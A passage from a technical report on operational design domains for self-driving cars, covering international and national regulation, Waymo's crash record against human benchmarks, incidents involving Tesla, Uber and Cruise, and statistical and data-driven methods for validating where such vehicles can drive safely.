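The templates contain simple checks. Lane width has a default of 2.7 m and must lie between 2.7 and 3.2 m. The direction of travel has no default, so an engineer has to choose left or right before the program will produce anything. In the paper's example, the engineer chooses Sweden, right-hand traffic and a speed of 15. When the researchers entered a lane speed of 31 against a ceiling of 30, the program refused and pointed to the line containing the rule. A rule can also link attributes. The paper gives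 the example of requiring lanes wider than 2.6 m wherever the ODD includes trucks, and an engineer could write the limit for rainy nights in the same way:

if rain > 0 and light = night, then speed ≤ 50

Other programs can read the finished file, and people can view it as a tree diagram. This should prevent the common mistake of test and design teams working from slightly different versions of the ODD. But the program only checks each number against a limit that somebody typed in earlier. It would have accepted a speed of 31 if the limit had been 40, whether or not the car could stop from that speed.

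Skoglund and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. They translated the standard into code by hand and warn that the result may have errors or omissions. Pkl keeps no record of versions, so engineers need another tool to show who changed a limit and why. They also have not yet developed the logic for checking the ODD against live conditions in a moving car.

### Limits written into law

The UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted Regulation 157 in 2020. The regulation at first allowed automated lane keeping only at up to 60 km/h, on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. In practice, this limited its use to traffic jams on motorways. An amendment adopted in 2022 raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and allowed automated lane changes. Each maker defines its own ODD within these limits and can still choose a lower maximum speed,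 such as 60 km/h.

A fixed limit is easy to check, but it doesn't account for what a particular car can do. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets no general maximum speed or road type for self-driving. Instead, the transport secretary may authorise a vehicle as self-driving if it can travel "safely and legally" without a person controlling or monitoring it, and the authorisation specifies where and in what circumstances it can do so. These limits also affect who is responsible, because a company must answer for how the vehicle drives itself, and a person in the driving seat has immunity from most driving offences while it does.

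The UN's general rules on automated driving, adopted in June 2026, also move away from fixed limits. In GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explains that the rules rely more on a maker's safety management, safety case and monitoring after sale than on strict tests with pass marks. The car must drive at least as well as a competent human driver, and the maker must show that it poses no unreasonable risk.

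The rules come as two regulations because countries approve vehicles in different ways. Global Technical Regulation 26 is a model that countries such as the United States can write into their own law. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals, and it is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the member countries on 30 July, and they have six months from then to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, Regulation 185 will take effect around the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave an earlier date, about a month after the vote, which is before the objection period ends.

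### Who chooses the ODD, and who checks it

The maker chooses the ODD in all of these systems. The important differences are who examines the choice and whether they do so before or after the car goes on sale.

Under Regulation 185, a national approval authority will assess the maker's case before sale. The European Union already has a similar procedure for fully automated vehicles under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which defines the ODD in almost the same words as J3016. It is less certain how well an authority can check the maker's case. In September 2026, the UK pointed out that Regulation 185 has no provisions for assessing some of its requirements, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In November, seven parties, including China, the EU and the United States, proposed revising the two UN instruments, with final drafts due by January 2029.

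In the United States, makers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes are mainly written for vehicles with a human driver. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) intervenes later, through investigations and recalls. States regulate some of what the federal rules leave out, and their approaches differ. California has required companies to declare an operational design domain (ODD) when they apply to deploy driverless cars.

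Federal policy was still at an early stage in late 2026. In a press release of 3 September, *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*, the US Department of Transportation promised the first safety standards for the competence of automated vehicles. NHTSA had scheduled a first request for comments on how to assess that competence for October, several steps short of a binding rule. It was also updating its voluntary guidance and would take comments until at least July 2027.

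The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in the House in February 2026, would define the ODD and the minimal risk condition in federal law and require makers to prepare a safety case that regulators can see, as Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* explains. A Senate bill would require makers to define the ODD, file it with NHTSA, publish it, and ensure that their systems do not operate outside it, according to Congress.wiki's *Stay in Your Lane Act*.

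China has gone furthest towards requiring outside testing. On 30 July 2026 it published GB 44721-2026, its first mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 driving, which applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* describes three layers of checks: a review of the company's ability to manage safety, an audit of its safety file, and third-party tests in simulation, on a track and on the road. Cheng (2026) reports in *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles* that makers must also tell users about the system's operational boundaries in manuals, on websites and on the car's displays.

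A separate, voluntary Chinese standard calls for makers to describe a wider set of conditions than the ODD. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* explains that these "design operating conditions" cover the state of the vehicle, the driver and the passengers as well as the road, traffic and weather. This is closer to Zhou and colleagues' broad sense of operating conditions. The driver's state matters even on a clear road, because a Level 3 car may need the driver to take over.

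A draft revision of China's road traffic law, published for comment in August 2026, would require makers to ensure that nobody can switch on automated driving outside these conditions, and would bar them from advertising the car in ways that contradict the conditions. The Senate bill has a similar aim. If makers only had to publish the ODD, one could declare a narrow ODD, sell a car that drives itself anywhere, and blame the owner after a crash outside the ODD.

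## Has limiting where they drive made self-driving cars safe?

The best evidence comes from Waymo, because it publishes both its crashes and the distance its cars drive. Waymo belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and runs driverless taxis in several American cities. It reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles.

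### Waymo's crash record

Waymo estimates that its cars had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. That is 55 fewer crashes, or about 3 instead of about 58. The estimate is imprecise because there were so few crashes, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 85% to 99%, assuming the human rate is exactly right. Waymo also estimates that its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing any injury and 82% fewer that set off an airbag.

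The reduction varies a great deal by type of crash. These are Waymo's figures for crashes with any reported injury:

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle front to another's rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
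| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Waymo's researchers published an earlier version of this comparison, covering 56.7 million miles, in a peer-reviewed journal (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*). They also found 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, with an interval of 87% to 99%. They found an 85% reduction in serious injuries, but the interval ran from 39% to 99% because there were so few cases.

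The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, did its own analysis in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). Robotaxi companies report far more than human drivers do. Until June 2025, federal rules required the companies to report almost any contact, and one report described a car scraping its underside as it turned into a car park. To account for this, the researchers read the description of each crash from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. Only 22% of the 736 crashes met or might have met that standard.

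Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% below the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas (interval 60% to 75%). Injury crashes were 81% less frequent. In two-vehicle rear-end crashes, another driver hit the Waymo 13 times and the Waymo hit another car twice, which helps explain why the improvement in Waymo's own figures is smallest for this type.

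Fifty million miles is too little driving to show whether Waymo's cars have fewer cyclist collisions or fatal crashes than human drivers. The cars had three collisions with cyclists, a rate 19% above the human one, but the uncertainty interval runs from 62% lower to 269% higher. They had no fatal crashes, but human drivers would have had only about one over the same distance.

Other companies publish little or no mileage, so nobody can calculate comparable crash rates for them. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) instead compares the mix of crashes, which doesn't require mileage. Across all the operators that file federal reports, driverless cars ran into the car in front about 12 times for every 100 times that someone ran into them from behind. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. Without the dominant operator, the estimate is about 14 per 100, with an interval of 0 to 45. Jang's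 method can't show whether driverless cars crash more or less often overall.

### Comparing like with like

Some streets are much more dangerous than others, so a fair test compares self-driving cars with human drivers on the same roads. In Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's rate in San Francisco is 0.67, which is 90% below the human rate there but only 66% below the human rate in Phoenix.

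Waymo and Teoh and colleagues both exclude freeways (motorways) from their crash figures for human drivers. Freeways usually have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so including them would make human drivers look safer than they are on the streets where Waymo's record comes from. The two benchmarks still differ. For each analysis, the table gives the human rate of injury crashes per million miles and how much lower Waymo's rate was.

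| City | Human rate, IIHS analysis | Waymo's reduction | Human rate, Waymo's analysis | Waymo's reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 81% | 1.95 | 71% |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 77% | 2.49 | 65% |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 76% | 6.71 | 90% |

Waymo raises the human rate by almost half because it assumes that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. This adjustment accounts for nearly the whole difference in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco it would only raise the rate from 1.27 to about 1.9. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from geography. The IIHS figure covers the whole urban area, including quieter suburbs, while Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. The exact percentages therefore depend heavily on the analyst's choices, but the reduction is large either way.

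Neither analysis could fully match the conditions in which Waymo's cars and human drivers drove. Teoh and colleagues report that 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. If Waymo's cars spent more of their time on slow streets, their crashes would tend to be less severe. On the other hand, a larger share of Waymo's crashes than of human drivers' crashes happened in the dark. Only two of Waymo's 64 crashes happened on wet roads, and Waymo notes that its cities had no appreciable snow.

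Empty cars also affect the figures, because a car with nobody inside has fewer people to injure. About half of Waymo's cars in the IIHS crashes were empty, and *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of the miles Waymo drives in California carry no passenger. Jang found that somebody was hurt in 28% of fairly serious crashes for driverless cars and 66% for human drivers, but in 44% for driverless cars with passengers. Empty cars account for about 42% of the gap between driverless cars and human drivers.

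Jang measured how often a crash hurts someone, not how often cars crash, so this finding doesn't mean that 42% of Waymo's safety advantage is an illusion. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that its cars also have 82% fewer airbag crashes. This is a good answer to the claim that empty seats explain most of the result.

The average human driver may be a low standard, because the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, a 2026 paper on insuring self-driving cars, summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92% lower than for drivers in general and 90% lower than for drivers of the newest cars. Sober, attentive drivers would be a harder standard, but nobody records how many miles they drive.

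### The people behind the car

These figures reflect the work of remote staff as well as the cars. When a Waymo car encounters something it can't interpret, it can contact a person in an office for more information. Waymo says the person provides context while the car still does the driving, and that this help is part of the reason it has been able to expand safely.

Federal crash data don't show how much help from remote workers matters. Teoh and colleagues point out that the reporting form has one category for these workers, whether they steer the car or only respond to its requests for guidance. The safety record therefore reflects the whole service, including the cars, maps, maintenance crews and remote staff. An owner who bought only the car might not get the same results.

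### Adding cities, freeways and snow

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, then added San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, on a limited scale, Austin in 2024. It usually starts in a new city with human specialists at the wheel, then runs the cars without them, and later opens the service to the public. It was still testing in Philadelphia in July 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

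Each launch has to rely largely on evidence from elsewhere. In 2023, Waymo drove only about 140,000 driverless miles in Los Angeles. At the human rate in Waymo's benchmark, a car would have about a one-in-three chance of an injury crash in that distance, so a first year without one would have been very little evidence of safety. Before a release, Waymo relies on a safety case, supported by tests and simulation. In one study, it reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

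Data from the road can then confirm or contradict the safety case. Teoh and colleagues found a crash rate in Austin 3% above that of human drivers, but from only two crashes. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles there and reported 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. As a service grows, total crashes can rise while the risk per mile falls. Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, reports that this happened in Los Angeles, where crashes tripled.

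Expanding to freeways is a bigger step than expanding to another city, because a car that stops in a freeway lane may be hit at high speed. Waymo employees were riding on freeways in Phoenix in early 2024, almost two years before the company offered such trips to the public in November 2025. Waymo's published comparison still covers only surface streets because the company has too few freeway miles, so the 95% figure for serious injuries gives no direct evidence about freeways.

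Waymo has tested with human specialists in snowy places such as Michigan's Upper Peninsula, but its crash comparison includes hardly any winter driving. Snow can hide lane markings, cover sensors and lengthen stopping distances all at once, so success in Phoenix is weak evidence that the cars would be safe in a Denver blizzard.

### A limit that the car doesn't enforce

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit a truck crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't make binding rules, found that the truck driver had failed to give way and that the Tesla driver hadn't reacted because he had relied too much on the automation.

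Tesla's manual said automatic steering was for controlled-access highways, which have no cross traffic. The road near Williston had ordinary junctions, and the system wasn't designed to recognise a truck crossing in front of the car. The driver could still switch it on there. He used Autopilot for 37 minutes of a 41-minute trip, and the car detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds in total.

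In 2017, the NTSB recommended that makers of such systems add safeguards that limit their use to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla held that such limits don't apply to a Level 2 system, because the driver is responsible for deciding where to use it. In March 2019, another Tesla on Autopilot drove into a crossing truck in Delray Beach, Florida, again on a road with cross traffic and again killing the Tesla's driver. This time, the NTSB named Tesla's failure to limit the system's use as a contributing cause.

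Tesla's argument is reasonable if drivers know the system's limits and keep watching the road. The Williston crash was evidence that people don't reliably do either, and Tesla could have used map data to block the system on roads with junctions. The block would sometimes have been a nuisance, for example where the map was out of date.

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States after an investigation by NHTSA, the federal regulator. According to the recall notice, the controls on automatic steering might not be enough to prevent misuse. Tesla's software update added more prominent alerts and extra checks, including for drivers who used the feature away from controlled-access highways, but it didn't confine the feature to those highways. NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 after linking foreseeable misuse to at least 13 fatal crashes. It then opened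 an inquiry into whether the update was adequate, partly because updated cars were still crashing.

NHTSA has since turned to Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a more capable Tesla system that also needs a driver's constant supervision. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) examines nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare, fog and dust. FSD relies on cameras, and Tesla had added software meant to detect when their view was poor. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this software failed to detect the problem or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla concluded that a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine.

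In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded this investigation of about 2.4 million cars to an engineering analysis, the stage at which it may seek a recall. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla in July, asks how far FSD can see in clear weather, fog, smoke and glare, and which poor conditions it can't recognise. The answers would describe much of what an ODD normally contains. The letter also lists public statements that may have misled drivers, including a post by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions".

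Making the car more cautious also has drawbacks. Drivers learn to ignore a system that warns of poor visibility too often, and in its letter NHTSA asks Tesla what it has done to reduce false alarms and whether those changes have caused the system to miss real hazards. NHTSA separately investigated 695,000 Teslas over unnecessary braking. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that the agency ended that investigation in July, citing a low demonstrated hazard. Another investigation, into 58 incidents in which FSD allegedly broke traffic laws, was still open in March, according to Electrek.

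Tesla also now runs cars that nobody supervises from the driver's seat. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), commercial service with the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, began in Austin on 3 September 2026. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla had certified that the car met federal standards. In October, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) reported that the agency was reviewing a petition covering about 1,000 vehicles. A passenger in a Cybercab can't take over in fog, so Tesla has to keep the car out of conditions it can't handle.

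### Hazards inside the permitted area

A company can also define the ODD too broadly. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The car was on an established test route, and its safety driver was looking at her phone.

The NTSB found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The car was travelling at about 70 km/h, so it was still more than 100 m from her, and the imaginary robotaxi in the previous section could stop from that speed in 37 m on a dry road. But Uber's software wasn't designed to account for pedestrians outside marked crossings. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and it discarded its record of her movements each time the classification changed, so it didn't predict that she would walk into the car's path. Uber had also programmed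 a one-second delay before emergency braking, to avoid braking for false alarms.

Uber could have prevented this crash by improving the software or by keeping the car off roads where people cross between junctions, which would have excluded most city streets. Instead, it relied on the safety driver to make up for the software's weakness on ordinary roads, and the NTSB criticised it for doing too little to make sure its drivers paid attention.

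Waymo had a less serious problem of the same kind with school buses. American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus puts out its stop sign and flashes its red lights, because children may be crossing. In late 2025, the school district in Austin reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed its buses at least 19 times since the start of the school year. Several of these incidents happened after a software update meant to fix the problem. The district asked Waymo to stay off the roads when buses were picking up and dropping off children, but Waymo declined. In December, Waymo recalled just over 3,000 vehicles to update their software.

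The district was proposing a temporary reduction in Waymo's operational design domain (ODD). This would have been easy to apply because school bus hours are known in advance, but Waymo would have lost its morning and afternoon trips. No child had been hurt, and Waymo argued that its cars were safer than human drivers overall. The district needed to know whether they were also safer around school buses, which an overall average doesn't show. The safety comparisons also count only crashes, so they leave out illegal passes in which the car hits nothing.

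Waymo's cars have also had trouble with flooded roads, which are harder to exclude. A street can be dry when the trip begins and under water ten minutes later, and a camera may not distinguish a shallow puddle from a deep one. Waymo could suspend service whenever forecasters issue a flood warning, but most streets in the area would still be passable. To exclude only the flooded streets, Waymo would need current information about which ones they are.

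### When the fallback causes harm

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but still hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over, as it was designed to do after a minor collision, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m).

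Pulling over is usually better than blocking traffic, but here the car needed to stay still. Restricting where the car drove would have done little to prevent the dragging, because the error was in how the car chose a minimal risk condition. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, after officials said the company had withheld video of the dragging. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond to collisions, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work in December 2024.

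Stopping can also be the wrong choice. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco darkened traffic lights across much of the city, and many Waymo cars stopped in the street. Waymo later said that its cars were designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop and had driven through more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to proceed. So many requests arrived at once that some cars had to wait, which added to the congestion.

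An example with invented numbers shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose that 20 remote workers can together answer 40 requests a minute and normally receive 10, so no request waits long. If a power cut raises the number to 100, the queue grows by 60 a minute, and after ten minutes a new request waits 15 minutes. The fallback fails when hundreds of cars need help for the same reason, even though it works well for a single car. Waymo paused its service during the power cut and said that it would give the cars information about regional outages so that they could act more decisively.

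The number of free remote workers was also an operating condition, though a list of roads and weather wouldn't include it. An operator could reduce service when the queue for remote help gets long, but it would have to act early because cars already on the road need somewhere to go.

### Did the restrictions cause the safety?

The comparison with human drivers isn't enough by itself to show whether limiting where Waymo's cars drive made them safe, because it compares them with people driving in roughly the same places. The more closely analysts match the roads, the more completely they remove any advantage Waymo gets from choosing easy ones, leaving mostly the effect of the car, its software and its support staff.

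The safety benefit of limiting where self-driving cars drive is largely unmeasured. To measure it, researchers would need to know how often the same cars would crash outside those limits. Nobody has that figure, because the cars don't carry passengers there without a driver, and companies have good reason not to try it just to collect the data.

Waymo's expansion provides some indirect evidence. Teoh and colleagues found a crash rate 68% below the human rate, note that earlier studies found similar reductions of 64% and 55%, and conclude that Waymo has maintained its level of safety as its domain has grown. This could mean that the limits were never very important, or that Waymo set them well. The company improved its cars over the same years and chose when to add each area, presumably once it thought the cars were ready.

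Comparing Waymo with Tesla doesn't isolate the effect of limiting where cars drive either. Waymo uses radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. It also owns and maintains its fleet and employs remote staff. Tesla's customers drive their own cars and have to supervise FSD themselves. Any of these differences could affect safety. Tesla's crashes in glare and fog do show that a system can run into conditions it handles badly without the car or the driver recognising them in time.

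A small domain was not enough to make Cruise's cars safe. Cruise ran most of its driverless service in part of one city, mainly on slow streets, and had 41 driverless crashes that Teoh and colleagues judged at least possibly worth reporting to the police. They had no mileage data and couldn't calculate a crash rate, so these figures don't show that Cruise was more dangerous than human drivers. But a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian on a city street where the company had permission to drive.

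The operators' strongest reply to sceptics is that keeping self-driving cars off the road can also get people hurt. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old child near a school in Santa Monica and caused minor injuries. Waymo says the car braked from about 17 mph to less than 6 mph before contact, and estimates, using a model, that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The NTSB is investigating. If Waymo's estimate is right and a human driver would have been there instead, keeping the car off that street could have left the child worse off.

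This reply is persuasive for the streets where Waymo has driven tens of millions of miles. No comparable record exists yet for freeways or snow, and the decision to allow driverless cars in those conditions depends on how well tests and simulation can predict what will happen.

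## How can engineers tell which conditions are safe?

Before a company lets its cars drive themselves in snow, it needs evidence that they will be safe. Years of driving in Phoenix, where it rarely snows, provide very little. Engineers can describe the new conditions and test the car in them. They can also map the conditions from recorded data, or prove that the car stays safe in a mathematical model of its surroundings.

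### Testing the conditions that experts describe

Most makers begin with experts who write down the conditions, as in an ODD, and then test the system in them. A safe system rarely fails, so testers often have to infer a low failure rate from seeing no failures at all. Suppose a system fails on each trial with an unknown probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p for which this chance is below 5%. The highest rate they can't rule out satisfies

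(1 − p)^n = 0.05, or n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 trips without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. To show with the same confidence that a car causes fewer than one death per 100 million miles, they need about 300 million miles without a death.

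In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock did this calculation for the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles and got 275 million miles. Driving that far would take 100 cars about twelve and a half years if they ran day and night at an average of 25 mph. They concluded that test-driving alone can't show that a car is safe enough before it goes on sale. Waymo's driverless cars had covered about that distance by June 2026, but only over years of public service, while the company changed its software and added cities.

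Railway engineers have the same problem. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) gives a figure of 300 million failure-free hours for the strictest of the four safety levels in industrial standards. A thousand identical units running continuously would need 34 years to accumulate that many hours.

Systems that are safer than required will also often fail this test. A car with half the accepted death rate would cause 1.5 deaths on average in 300 million miles, so it has a 22% chance of finishing the test without one. If a death occurs, the testers can't simply extend the test until the car passes. A test of 474 million miles with at most one death gives the same 95% confidence, but only if the testers chose it at the start. If they start with the shorter test and switch to the longer one after a death, a car with exactly the accepted death rate has a 7.6%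 chance of passing overall, instead of 5%. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) warns against extending tests in this way.

A fairer test would pass 95% of cars whose death rate is half the accepted limit and fail 95% of cars whose rate is at the limit. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives a formula for how many miles such a test needs. For a limit of one death per 100 million miles, it needs about 3.2 billion miles.

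These figures are all for a single mix of conditions. For an ODD with ten attributes of four values each, showing that the failure rate is below one in 1,000 in each of the 4^10, or 1,048,576, combinations would take about 3.1 billion trials without a failure. Engineers can skip combinations that never occur, such as snow on a hot day, and can settle for testing every pair of values from different attributes. There are only 720 such pairs and each trial covers 45, so a few dozen well-chosen trials are enough. This could expose a problem like the robotaxi's on rainy nights. But one success with each pair is almost no evidence of a low failure rate, and a problem that occurs only when three attributes have particular values may never come up.

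### What can shorten the test

Engineers can save a lot of driving by staging rare events instead of waiting for them. ISO 21448, the standard on hazards that arise without a fault, allows makers to split the rate of a hazardous event into two parts:

rate of hazardous events = rate of triggering situations × probability of failure in such a situation

Suppose someone steps out in front of the car once every 10,000 miles, and the accepted limit is one collision per 100 million miles. The car can then fail in at most one of every 10,000 such encounters. By the rule of three, testers need 30,000 encounters without a collision, which would take 300 million miles on the road but can be staged much faster on a track or in a simulator. They also have to estimate how often people step out, which adds uncertainty. To be 95% confident overall, they could require 97.5% confidence in each estimate,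 which raises the number of encounters to about 37,000. Staged encounters can replace road miles if they resemble encounters on the street, but only for triggers that engineers have thought of.

Backup systems can reduce the testing needed in a similar way. If two sensors each miss a pedestrian once in 10,000 encounters, and their errors are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in 100 million. Engineers can then test each sensor separately in tens of thousands of trials, instead of testing the pair in hundreds of millions. But heavy rain may affect both sensors. If even 1% of one sensor's misses have a cause that makes the other miss too, both miss the pedestrian about once in a million encounters, 100 times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

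A simulator can repeat an encounter at any speed and light level, including encounters too dangerous to stage. Its results apply to the road only if it reproduces whatever affects the car's driving, such as how headlights reflect off wet asphalt into a camera. Engineers have to check this against real data from the same conditions, but they have little data from the conditions they most want to simulate. Betschinske and colleagues compared ten ways of reducing road tests, including simulated driving, and found that none could fully replace them.

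Engineers can also choose tests according to how people will use the system. Wiesbrock gives the example of a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, which its maker wants to sell in Germany with a promise of 90% accuracy. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94%, and one who uses the opposite mix measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so either tester could reweight the results to match and get the true figure, 90.7%, without any new photographs.

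A correctly weighted average can still hide a group that the system serves badly. In another of Wiesbrock's examples, a train may fail to detect at most one person in 100 million. It misses one light-skinned person in 10 billion and one dark-skinned person in 50 million. If the two groups are equally common, the average is almost exactly at the limit, but the rate for dark-skinned people is twice the limit. Wiesbrock proposes applying the limit to each group separately, which requires more testing.

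Testers can also run extra trips in difficult conditions and correct for the excess afterwards, which is called importance sampling. If 1% of real trips are on rainy nights, 10,000 randomly chosen test trips include only about 100 rainy nights. A tester could instead make 5,000 of the trips on rainy nights, then count each of those as 0.02 of a trip and each of the others as 1.98. This gives a much better estimate of the overall failure rate if most failures happen on rainy nights. If most happen in other conditions, the tester has only about half as many trips in which to find them. Betschinske and colleagues found no published road test that used importance sampling, partly because so many features of a route can affect the car.

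### Carrying evidence over from other conditions

Companies want credit for what they have already tested. Bayesian statistics allows this by starting from a prior, which states how likely each failure rate seemed before the test. The choice of prior can greatly change how much testing is required. According to Betschinske and colleagues, a prior that treats all rates as equally likely gives the same answer as the rule of three, which requires 300 million miles without a death. Another common choice, the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight on very low rates and requires only 192 million. The car is equally safe in both calculations, and Betschinske and colleagues conclude that switching to Bayesian methods doesn't by itself justify a shorter test.

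Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) take a more cautious approach in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*. They write down a few beliefs that an engineer could defend, then calculate the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with those beliefs would give. In their example, a car has driven in a city in winter and will now drive there in summer. Difficult situations make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, so the engineer is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous.

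The engineer wants to show that the car fails in fewer than one in 1,000 summer situations. After 200 summer situations without a failure, the engineer can be 84.4% confident of this if the winter record is ignored. Adding 1,000 winter situations without a failure raises that confidence to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more summer situations would. Further winter driving adds less and less.

A company moving from Phoenix to Denver in January would probably get much less credit for its earlier results, because it couldn't plausibly claim that the new conditions were no worse. The calculation also assumes that the car's software stays the same, since even a small change can mean that older results no longer represent how the car drives.

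### Learning the domain from data

Experts can usually give a range for each attribute, but they may not know which combinations occur together. For example, a speed and an altitude might each be normal for an aircraft, even though no aircraft flies at that speed at that altitude. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly from the German Aerospace Center, proposes deriving the ODD from records of past operation.

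Each record becomes a point in a space with one dimension per attribute. The method places a smooth bump, called a kernel, around every point. The height of bump i at a new condition x is

a_i(x) = exp(−½ × sum over attributes of (distance from record i / width of bump i)²)

This is 1 at the record itself and falls towards 0 further away. The method then combines all N bumps into a single score:

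score(x) = 1 − (1 − a_1(x)) × (1 − a_2(x)) × … × (1 − a_N(x))

If one nearby record contributes 0.6 and another 0.5, the score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.8. A condition belongs to the ODD if its score reaches a threshold.

Where records are dense, the bumps are wide enough to bridge the usual gaps between neighbours. An isolated record gets a narrow bump, so one unusual flight doesn't bring a large untested region into the ODD. To choose the threshold, the researchers set aside some acceptable records and pick a value that would wrongly exclude at most a chosen share of similar records in future, such as 10%. If they also have records of conditions that must stay outside the ODD, they narrow the nearest bumps until each of those points scores low enough to be excluded.

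The researchers tested the method on two experimental parts of ACAS X, a new system that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft. One part gives vertical instructions, such as to climb, and the other gives horizontal ones. Earlier research had defined each part's domain, so they could check the learned ODD against a known answer. They used a million test points for each part.

| | Vertical | Horizontal |
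|---|---|---|
| Recorded states | 622,110 | 385,925 |
| Test points inside the known domain | 79% | 74% |
| Accepted points that were inside it | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Points inside it that the method accepted | 59% | 46% |

The last row uses a threshold set to wrongly exclude 10% of records. The method almost never accepted a point outside the known domain, but it left out about half of the points inside it, mainly because the recorded flights had never been near them. For a safety system, wrongly excluding points is better than wrongly accepting them, but it would still mean switching the system off in many conditions that engineers had meant it to handle.

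The researchers also removed a region in which two aircraft are within 300 feet of each other in altitude and at most eight seconds from their closest approach. A simpler method draws the tightest shape without dents around the remaining records. It wrongly accepted 55% of test points from the removed region. The kernel method accepted 4.2%, or 0.55% once the researchers had specified which points to exclude.

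More attributes make the problem harder. In an artificial domain with five attributes and 1,000 records, a fixed threshold of 0.5 let in 86% of the points it should have excluded. Thresholds based on the set-aside records let in at most 6% of such points in tests that included this domain.

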